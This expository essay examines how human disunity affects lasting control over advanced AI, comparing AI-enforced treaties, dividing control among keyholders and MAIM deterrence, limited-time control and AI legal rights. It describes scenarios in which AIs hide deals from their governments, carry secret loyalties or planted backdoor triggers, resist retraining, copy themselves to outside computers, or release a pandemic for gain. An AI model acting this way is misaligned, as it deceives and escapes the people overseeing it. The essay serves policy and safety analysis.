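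If a coalition could become stable in stages, that would weaken the argument that even a small annual risk eventually breaks any coalition. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will eventually enter one. A coalition could therefore become permanently stable before it breaks up. If each year it has a 1 percent chance of breaking up and a 2 percent chance of becoming permanently stable, it has about a 67 percent chance of becoming stable first and then lasting as long as it needs to.

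A faction that seized control after a split could use the same methods to stay in power, so the coalition's members would have to reach that stage together.

### Agreements that AIs enforce

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree about values could jointly design AIs to uphold a compromise and give those AIs the military power to enforce it. Such an AI-enforced agreement would offer a way around the commitment problem, because the parties would no longer have to trust each other's future intentions.

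Two rival states could agree to limit how quickly each improves its military AI. Their engineers would draw up the terms and train an AI to enforce them, and each side would test it. The states would then install it in their data centres and weapons a little at a time, so that neither was ever much more exposed than the other. If one government ordered a secret training run ten years later, the AI would stop that government's chips from carrying it out and its drones from defending the site.

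An enforcer could change incentives a lot. Without one, a state that expects to win permanently by defecting can't be deterred by the loss of future cooperation. Suppose shared restraint is worth 3 a year to this state, a successful bid for dominance 50 a year and a failed one 1 a year. If the enforcer stops such bids with probability *q*, a bid is worth 50(1 − *q*) + *q* a year on average. This is less than 3 once *q* is above 47/49, or about 96 percent. Restraint is then the better choice no matter how much the state cares about the future. A state that keeps to the agreement also doesn't have to punish the defector by racing.

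The best-known example is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one ending, the United States and China each have a superhuman AI by mid-2028. The American AI, Safer-4, is loyal, but the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is secretly disloyal and offers Safer-4 a private deal. Safer-4 and its American partners would get most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 would get the rest, and Safer-4 could do more or less as it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2 would even accept the overthrow of China's government in return for a few percent more.

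Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. They do this at the same pace, under international monitoring, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips on both sides run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home.

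The agreement holds, but only one of the governments knows what it has agreed to. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty that both sides can accept and the same AI will enforce. Around 2030, the AIs help protesters bring down the Chinese Communist Party. The scenario therefore illustrates a lasting bargain between two AIs better than one between two states. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending, which they wrote as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point.

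*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario written with Kokotajlo's team, describes the installation in more detail. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and manufacturing enough new ones takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hope that they have kept hidden computing below 5 percent of the total. Even at the end, the AIs that designed Consensus-1 are not entirely sure that its goals include their bargain. No scenario is evidence that a treaty AI would work, but this one shows how much could go wrong before the enforcer was in place.

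States might prefer something less drastic. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that obey their own state except where an order would breach a designated treaty. A government could still use its agents for logistics, trade or intelligence, but they would refuse to attack, say, a power grid that the treaty protected. No single AI would hold power over both states. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests a similar rule within countries, requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Under either proposal, a government or faction might secretly run other agents without these limits, so both would work only as well as the inspections for such agents. Consensus-1, by contrast, would control enough hardware to tolerate some cheating.

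### Getting to the first agreement

Finnveden and colleagues argue that very stable institutions are feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They think getting different actors to agree is a much larger obstacle than the cost. Their case for an institution that lasts millions of years starts with a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up. A critic could fairly say that this assumes away most of the problem of disunity.

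But it requires much less than permanent unity, because the powers would have to stay united only until the enforcer was working. A coalition with a 1 percent risk of breaking up each year would have about a 95 percent chance of lasting through a five-year installation.

But the risk would probably be unusually high in those years. A state with a lead in AI would know this was its last chance to use that lead, and so would its rivals. Replacing chips at the same pace would help, but each side would still worry about what the other had hidden.

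Some of this worry comes from facts that states can't safely reveal. Assadi gives the example of the United States trying to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, when the proof might show an enemy how to prevent the retaliation. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help. He also thinks AI assistants could help negotiators foresee the results of failure. He notes that Germany, Russia and Austria might not have gone to war in 1914 if they had foreseen how large the war would become. So AI might make the first agreement easier to reach as well as to enforce, though better forecasts might make a state that was confident of winning less willing to compromise.

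The parties also need a solution to alignment. Finnveden and colleagues expect that without one, misaligned AIs would probably end up ruling the world, and human unity would then hardly matter. Even if engineers knew how to align an AI with a treaty, each party would have to be convinced that they had done so with the AI chosen as enforcer, because another party that helped build it might have planted a hidden flaw.

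Such a flaw could be very hard to find. One state's engineers could multiply two very large prime numbers and train the enforcer to change sides if it ever sees those primes. The enforcer can check the primes by multiplying them, but nobody can work them out from the product with ordinary methods. The other state's testers could therefore run millions of simulated crises without triggering the betrayal. Finnveden and colleagues discuss such inputs, which an AI can recognise but its testers can't produce. They suggest supervising the AI whenever it meets something unprecedented, and examining its internal workings for signs of bad intentions.

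Both safeguards work best if the inspectors are at least as capable as the system they inspect. A dominant institution could ensure this by never building anything much cleverer than its existing testers. A state whose AI was weaker than its treaty partner's would not have that option. It could insist on an enforcer simple enough for its own experts to understand, but a simple enforcer might fail to catch a government cheating with the help of a much more capable AI. If the state relied on its own AI and that AI was secretly disloyal, as Beijing's is in *AI 2027*, inspection would give it false confidence.

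### Rivals who don't want a bargain

An agreement helps only those who prefer it to fighting. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition could ruin the future. One is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so a binding agreement benefits both. The other is that some agents may have an advantage because of what they value. His extreme example is "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

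A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, while someone who had a use for the galaxy would hesitate. Nobody could offer the locust anything to slow down, because it wants speed. The only options are to prevent such agents from arising or to stop them from becoming powerful. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating them, along with enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power.

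He doubts whether this is possible. The controllers would have to foresee outside threats as well as conflicts and changing values among themselves. They would face constant pressure, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over those that don't. The attempt could also end in totalitarian rule or stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

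A commenter on the talk thinks this exaggerates the danger, and puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value on average. If that is right, those who wanted to could hold on to their own territory with much less central control. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and it's hard to see what experience could justify it.

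On Earth, the people most like locusts are those no offer would satisfy, such as a movement convinced that controlling AIs is slavery. Most human factions are easier to bargain with. But a permanent agreement would have to deal with every faction that ever arose, including those that had no part in the original deal, and coerce any that rejected it.

### Whether people would still be in control

Consensus-1's promise is credible because nobody can correct or stop it once it is running on most of the world's chips. A coalition that relied on such an enforcer would preserve its bargain by giving up control of at least one extremely powerful AI.

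People might keep control of everything the treaty didn't cover, much as citizens can govern themselves under a constitution with a clause that no majority may amend. However, citizens can replace such a constitution if enough of them refuse to obey it, because enforcing it depends on judges and soldiers, who are citizens too. People couldn't do the same with a treaty enforced by an AI that didn't need their help.

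Finnveden and colleagues describe a more flexible institution that resists all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A treaty AI might accept any amendment that both states supported. The states would then control it jointly, although neither could escape it alone. But if the AI misread the treaty in one state's favour, that state could veto the correction. The AI would also have to decide who spoke for each state. If generals overthrew one of the governments, it would have to take orders from either the generals or the ministers in exile, and the founders would have needed to settle in advance which.

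The founders could instead make the enforcer's authority expire every 20 years unless both states renewed it. This would give each generation a choice, but it would also bring back the commitment problem, since a state growing stronger could wait for the expiry date and then demand better terms.

Kokotajlo's team has since moved towards reversibility. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes their preferred scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, where AIs rapidly build ever better AIs. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading power widely, and the arrangement stays reversible. People keep control under this plan but can still defect, so the two countries would have to keep cooperating until 2040 without an enforcer that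 both had to obey.

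## The case for dividing control among many people

An AI that enforced a treaty on everyone would hold a coalition together by giving one system power over all the members. Other writers think concentrated power is a greater danger than disunity, and that people will keep control of AI for longer if rivals can check one another. They see some disunity as useful because, if a company or government wants to loosen its control over AI or use its AIs against everyone else, its rivals have a motive to stop it and may have the means.

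### Why a coup might no longer need followers

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, but very few in mature democracies. Forethought argues that coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 12 percent. If AIs that obey the plotters replace 18 of the officers, the chance rises to 81 percent. The plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

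AIs could come to obey one person openly. An army in a hurry might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone having decided which takes priority if they conflict. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which is a respectable reason to ask for obedience. A leader could make this request during a war, when few people would want to object.

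Hidden loyalties would be harder to guard against. In the scenario where a chief executive has obedient AIs build secretly loyal successors, an army might test its new weapons thoroughly and still miss the hidden loyalty, because it entered the company's internal models long before the army was involved. The testers might also have weaker AI than the company.

Leaders could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. AI companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and once AIs do most AI research, a few months could be an enormous lead. Forethought imagines a group of officers with exclusive access to the best hacking tools. They break into the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and make it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Because coups often succeed by looking inevitable, this one might succeed without using any robots.

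All this assumes AIs that outperform top human experts at work such as designing weapons and hacking. Much of Forethought's case consists of scenarios, but its point about followers doesn't depend on the scenarios' details. Even a successful plotter might not stay in control of AI for long, since AIs that had only pretended to be loyal could take power for themselves.

### Making leaders depend on people again

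Most of Forethought's remedies are meant to restore the need for many people's consent. An army could put each officer in charge of only a few autonomous weapons, so that a general would need human subordinates to command a large force. It could also require several officials to approve any order for large numbers of weapons to act together, and let a court veto the order. Buying from several suppliers would keep any one of them from subverting enough weapons for a coup. But the suppliers would have to use AIs from different companies, because a hidden loyalty in one widely used model could spread to every supplier's weapons. If these measures failed, people could use a remote off switch that worked even if the weapon's AI disobeyed.

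AI companies would train their models to refuse to help with coups or with planting hidden loyalties. They would let outside auditors examine the models' inner workings and training data, and split development between teams so that nobody controlled every stage. They would give employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties access to their strongest models, and monitor how each group used them.

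A leader set on taking power could undo many of these measures. Forethought replies that many potential usurpers would try only if an easy chance came up. It also argues that powerful people who can't tell which of them would end up ruling have a reason to agree now that none of them should. That reason weakens as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

Keeping AI development divided also has drawbacks. Forethought would avoid merging it into a single national project unless other risks made this necessary, because the government would then depend on one supplier and nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its work. But it acknowledges that a single project might race less, invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. Keeping several companies in business lets more rivals watch each one but also adds competitors to the race.

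### Rival states that threaten sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies similar reasoning to states. It predicts that if one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, they will sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

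The argument is that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons fast enough to overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. Those rivals couldn't rely on its promises, so they would rather wreck the project than let it finish. They probably could, because the most advanced AI needs chips from a fragile supply chain and data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They could begin with covert hacking and escalate as far as missile strikes if the state persisted. A government that expects such attacks has a reason to hold its own project back and accept inspections.

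Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without humans. This could make one state dominant, but its government could also lose control of the resulting AI, which would harm other countries too. Deterrence could therefore stop a state from loosening its control of AI even if everyone in it wanted to.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has several advantages over MAIM. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who fired, and enough of its own missiles survive to make devastating retaliation very likely. AI progress, by contrast, comes in small steps, often out of sight. A laboratory might let AIs do 60 percent of its research this year, 75 percent next year and 90 percent the year after, and it would be hard to say which step justified an attack.

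Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention, so it doesn't require retaliation or proof of who did the sabotage. They also don't think a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney use much the same policy as evidence against MAIM, because China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project if a cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response.

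The saboteurs would also need to know what their rivals were doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes this as a bigger problem than the proposal acknowledges. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that the plan is circular, because states would obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but couldn't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. MIRI also worries that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years. MIRI proposes deterring much earlier steps, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

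Even successful sabotage might only delay a project, since developers can resume training from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of its potential targets. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because it loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked. If anything, halting is worse, since an attack might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the project continues, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid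 provoking anyone. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but permanent control would require much more.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the theory is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give the theory about a 25 percent chance of working. He thinks verification is crucial to whether the standoff could then last for years or decades. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope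 only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand any outcome of the AI race, without trying to win or slow it.

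### Five keyholders

Whether dividing control makes it safer depends on what each party can do alone. Suppose five people hold the keys to a system that keeps a powerful AI within limits, and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of wanting to loosen them. If any one of them can do it, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If three must agree, the risk is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵,

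or about 0.1 percent. (The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five of them want to.) The limits would have about an 89 percent chance of lasting a century under the quorum of three, and almost none if each keyholder could act alone.

The same five people, with the same doubts, can be a very weak safeguard or quite a strong one. But the quorum is strong only if they change their minds for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a war scare that makes all five want to loosen control, and that private reasons bring each person's total chance of wanting this to 5 percent. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

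| Who must agree | Reasons unrelated | Some pressure shared | All five always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 16% | 5% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 2% | 5% |

The war scare cuts the limits' chance of lasting a century under the quorum of three from 89 percent to 13 percent. Requiring all five to agree hardly helps, because the scare sways all five. Less dramatic pressures could have the same effect, such as the keyholders all asking the same AI model for advice or the AIs making them all the same offer. A good quorum therefore needs people with different employers, governments and sources of information. Forethought wants military suppliers to use AIs from different companies for the same reason.

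The calculation also treats each year as independent of the last, but someone who comes to believe that AIs deserve freedom will probably still believe it the next year. If every change of mind is permanent, there is a better than even chance that after 14 years at least three of the five keyholders will want to loosen control. Replacing keyholders regularly would help, unless their successors already believed that AIs deserve freedom.

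A quorum can also abuse its power. Forethought considers having a committee settle disputes over how AIs should interpret their rules, but warns that the committee could stage a coup if powerful AIs deferred to it completely. Courts don't have this power today, because soldiers would be unlikely to support a supreme court that declared itself the government. Similarly, if AIs obey any order from three of the five keyholders, any three could take over. It would be safer if the keys unlocked only specific permissions and the AIs refused orders outside them.

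### When everyone means well

A keyholder might loosen control because she wrongly thinks doing so is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this becomes more likely as more people can act alone, even if they all want only the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

In one model, each person estimates an action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly going ahead. If *N* people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, or about 50 percent for four people and 58 percent for five. If the five decide by majority vote, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

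Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

If people can't hold a vote, each can correct for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if her estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above the point where it looks worthwhile. A person who knows that three equally informed colleagues have declined to free an AI should consider that she may have missed something.

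Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour such deference, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that acting alone may have done good in the past partly because people were too deferential in other ways.

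It makes sense to treat exposing an abuse of AI differently from loosening control over AI. Forethought wants strong protections for whistleblowers. A single employee who reveals an AI system's hidden loyalty gives everyone else a chance to respond, while one who publishes a dangerous model's weights leaves them with far fewer choices.

### Loosening control and stopping an AI

If loosening control over an AI and shutting it down require the same quorum, raising that quorum to make loosening harder also makes an emergency shutdown harder. Suppose an AI starts copying itself to outside computers at night, and each of five keyholders has an independent 50 percent chance of seeing the alert and approving a shutdown within the hour. If any one of them can order the shutdown, the chance of stopping the AI in time is 97 percent. If three must agree, it is 50 percent, and if all five must, it is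 3 percent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting any one party block an action creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a shutdown requires unanimity, the keyholder most optimistic about the AI can keep it running by withholding approval.

It would be better to let any keyholder stop the AI, but require at least three to loosen control. The drawback is false alarms. If each of five keyholders independently has a 5 percent chance per year of ordering a needless stop, there will be at least one in about 23 percent of years. That might be tolerable for an AI that designs furniture, but if it runs hospitals, people would soon want to remove the switch. One compromise would be to let a single keyholder pause the AI for two days and require three to keep it off for longer. But then the AI would restart after two days if three keyholders couldn't agree to keep it off, even if the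 emergency was real.

MAIM also lets any one party stop a project, but the stakes are much higher. A government that misread a rival's project could bomb a harmless data centre, and a later apology might not prevent a war.

Dividing control does the most harm when each party has a complete AI system. If five companies each hold the weights of a dangerous model and each has a 5 percent chance per year of releasing it, adding five more such companies raises the yearly risk of a release from 23 to 40 percent. The new companies could watch the old ones, but they couldn't stop a release by watching. Sharing access to a guarded model would be safer than handing out copies, because the guards could still enforce a veto.

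A country could require all its companies by law to use such a system. Rival states would have to agree to one, as they would to an AI-enforced treaty, and some might refuse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the world's climate. Four promise to respect a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to act whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for denying the fifth nation a vote, but it could still alter the climate without one.

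## The case that permanent control is the wrong aim

AI-enforced treaties and quorums of keyholders are ways to make human control of AI last. If control doesn't have to last, human disunity may matter much less. Some researchers want people to oversee AIs only until the AIs are trustworthy. Others would give AIs legal rights so that peace wouldn't depend on controlling them. Still others would not build superintelligence at all. Each plan still needs people to cooperate, but on different things and for different lengths of time.

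### Control for a limited time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was the critic who told Barnett that people might lose some influence to AIs once and then keep the rest. He expects the loss to stop because mostly corrigible AIs could help people make the next AIs more corrigible, so errors would shrink with each generation. People could also live under the protection of such AIs while slowly improving their own minds and choosing their successors, even if the world outside came to look very alien. He thinks that four years of work by extremely powerful AIs could make a great deal of progress towards solving alignment.

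Barnett agrees that governments will probably slow AI down, but he doesn't expect them to keep doing so for centuries, and he thinks some misalignment will eventually slip through. He also thinks corrigible AIs will lose out to more independent ones, but he and Greenblatt partly mean different things by "corrigible". Barnett means an AI that helps its users and has no long-term projects of its own. Greenblatt would call an AI corrigible even if it gathered as much power as it could on people's behalf, as long as it let them decide later how to use it. Such an AI could be as independent as Barnett thinks competition requires. They do disagree about whether anyone can build one, and neither has much evidence.

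Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes what the end of the period might involve. It assumes that people can't keep control of sufficiently capable AIs that want to escape it, so they will have to trust some AIs at some point. Under its proposal, people would hand safety research to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. Those AIs would align their successors, deal with threats such as rival AI projects and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern Earth, and the AIs would stay corrigible to a group of humans or a human-run institution, perhaps part of the US government.

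A plan like this can work despite a lot of disunity. If a coalition has a 5 percent chance of breaking each year, it has an 81 percent chance of lasting four years but only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century. Governments and companies that get on badly might still manage four years.

The period might be even shorter. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said he expected AIs to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. If that happened, he would expect AIs that beat all humans at their jobs to follow, probably within a year. Redwood Research thinks well-prepared AIs would have perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month. But it warns that deferring to AIs in a rush poses huge risks, and it would much prefer more time.

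The time available to check an AI before handing over control depends on human rivals. If a company is three months ahead and needs six months to check its AI, it can hand over control too early, persuade its rivals to wait, or let one of them go first. The last two options may be no safer, because the rivals might not wait, and the one that went first might check its AI less carefully. So disunity could cut the time for checking short, even though the plan doesn't need unity for long.

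Somebody also has to decide when the period ends. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust once AIs could take over if they chose to. They have handed over decisions once AIs settle the important questions in practice, like a vizier who runs a kingdom while a child king keeps formal authority. The draft predicts that leaders will hand over trust too early, when the AIs might still be dangerous, and decisions too late, when humans are mostly getting in the way.

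A commenter on the draft doubts that anyone will ever make a decision that clearly feels like handing over trust. Shareholders, for example, already depend on employees not to wreck their companies, and nobody remembers agreeing to that. Without a clear decision, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the developer most easily satisfied that AI can be trusted may end the period of human control for everyone. A joint body with a veto could reduce this risk, but it would have to hold together just when the first country to hand over control stood to gain the most.

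Even after a successful handover, people would still have to decide whose orders the AIs should follow. If the AIs stay corrigible to a committee, its members might give them opposite orders 40 years later, or one faction might try to expel the others. People could avoid this by letting the AIs make the final decisions too, but then humans would no longer be in control. Control for a limited time therefore makes the technical work temporary, but people still need lasting unity unless they are prepared, at the end, to live with AIs that nobody can correct.

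### Legal rights in place of control

Greenblatt thinks people might pay AIs for good behaviour, for instance by promising them 2 to 10 percent of an AI company's shares if later investigation with better tools found that the AIs hadn't tried to cheat people. Other writers would give AIs the right to earn and own things.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts with a game between humans and AIs under present law. The AIs are misaligned, can plan strategically and are roughly as capable as people. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means taking away people's ability to pursue their own goals. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

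| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so humans and the AI both attack, and each side gets a payoff of 1000. Current law encourages these attacks by treating an AI as its owner's property. A company gains from deleting a misaligned AI and replacing it with a better one, while everybody shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

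A right not to be deleted might not be enough to keep the peace. People could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them better. The AIs must get more than 1000, or they will rebel, and humans must keep more than 3000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5000, both conditions can be met, for example by giving the AIs 1500 and the humans 3500. If it is worth only 3999, no division meets both conditions. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans could gain by breaking it.

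Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. An AI that wanted computing power might design a vaccine in return for time on somebody's chips. It would need to own what it earned and be able to sue anyone who cheated or damaged it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and claim compensation for harm, as companies do. Courts could enforce billions of these small contracts, but not a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave no courts.

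If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades raise the value of peace from 3000 to more than 5000 for each side. Only the bottom-right cell of the table changes, but that is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, to give AIs confidence that humans will keep the peace.

The calculation leaves out impatience. If the parties are impatient, even an endless series of trades may be worth too little to keep the peace, so Salib and Goldstein aren't quite right that including impatience would simply mean more trades were necessary. If each trade counts for *w* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which is more than 5000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. Almost nobody would be patient enough with one trade a year, but with one trade a day, a party would only need to value next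 year about 80 percent as much as this year. Peace therefore depends on trade being large and frequent compared with what an attacker could seize.

Trade also has to remain worthwhile as AIs improve. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even if AIs became better than people at everything. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because steering robots would use up chips that it needed for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, it would be competing with people for something they need to survive, and it might do better to seize the power supply. (Mohseni's bargaining model likewise implies that the gains from trade vanish once AIs no longer need people.)

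Even without trade, humans and AIs might both prefer peace because war destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peace that divided between them the 20 percent that war would destroy. If the AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent and humans 4 percent. Peace would still benefit both sides, but humans could hope to keep at most 24 percent. To make war less attractive, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. People would have to agree on who controlled that system.

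### Rights still need a coalition

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, as models of war often treat a country, which leaves out the difficulty that disunity creates. Humans keep their side of the bargain only if judges, police and governments honour the rights that the law gives AIs. If one country kept confiscating AIs' earnings, AIs elsewhere might simply avoid it, as investors avoid countries that seize factories. But if they expected other countries to follow, they might decide that the peace was ending and attack before humans did.

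The rights would also have limits, since Salib and Goldstein oppose rights for AIs to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They suggest that AIs might have to log how they use computing power and get human oversight before increasing their own abilities. A country that waived these duties could attract the richest AIs, much as a tax haven attracts companies, which would put pressure on other countries to waive them too. So a coalition would still have to enforce the limits, though this would be a narrower job than controlling everything AIs do.

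Rights might also be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein answer that if AIs tried to disempower humanity or caused immense harm, people would probably unite around the view that it was no longer safe to share the world with them. But by then, many people might be working for AIs, renting buildings to them or living on the taxes they paid. According to the argument from disunity, some of these people would take the AIs' side. The proposal also has an internal tension, because if people could easily unite to withdraw the rights, AIs would have less reason to rely on those rights.

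Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that legal freedoms would make AIs less likely to deceive people. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a person. If it could own property, it would probably get more paperclips by running a business than by committing fraud and risking deactivation. He thinks a well-designed legal system could give most AIs strong reasons to cooperate. He would keep safeguards and controls on AIs alongside these rights.

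The commenter who thinks AIs would test any limit that people set replies with an example in which an AI could double its wealth if the people it works with fell ill. If it releases a pandemic, it has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would come out 20 percent ahead on average. Barnett may be right about most AIs, but a single AI that took this gamble could kill a great many people. Rights seem more likely to help with AIs that want to keep what they have than with those that can gain a lot from one secret crime.

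### Whether AIs would leave idle owners alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that even AIs with no use for human workers would leave idle human owners alone, because seizing human property would set a precedent that other AIs would fear. He compares this to the situation of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that taking everything Alaskans own would destroy everyone's trust in property, and the economy with it.

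He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" the natural dividing line in a conflict. AIs with property might be shareholders, or work for or compete with particular humans, so their interests would differ. If they had no rights, they would share a grievance and have little to lose, as slaves did before past revolts. Human disunity would still produce factions if AIs had rights, but there would probably be AIs in every faction, each with something to lose if property stopped being secure.

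In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could easily take the property of people who produce nothing while leaving productive owners alone. He argues that an AI still doing valuable work would have no reason to feel threatened by this.

Assadi answers that working AIs will expect better AIs to replace them eventually. They will then be living on savings, as the humans are, so they won't want a rule that lets those who are still useful rob those who aren't. Even an AI that never expected to become obsolete might worry that weaker AIs, if they thought they would be robbed next, might go on strike or demand higher wages.

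Filan points out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the computers. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. Filan then asks why people who expect AIs to surpass them still eat pigs, if treating weaker creatures well sets a useful precedent. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan doesn't think most people who work on AI risk are vegetarians, even though they have certainly thought about stronger AIs.

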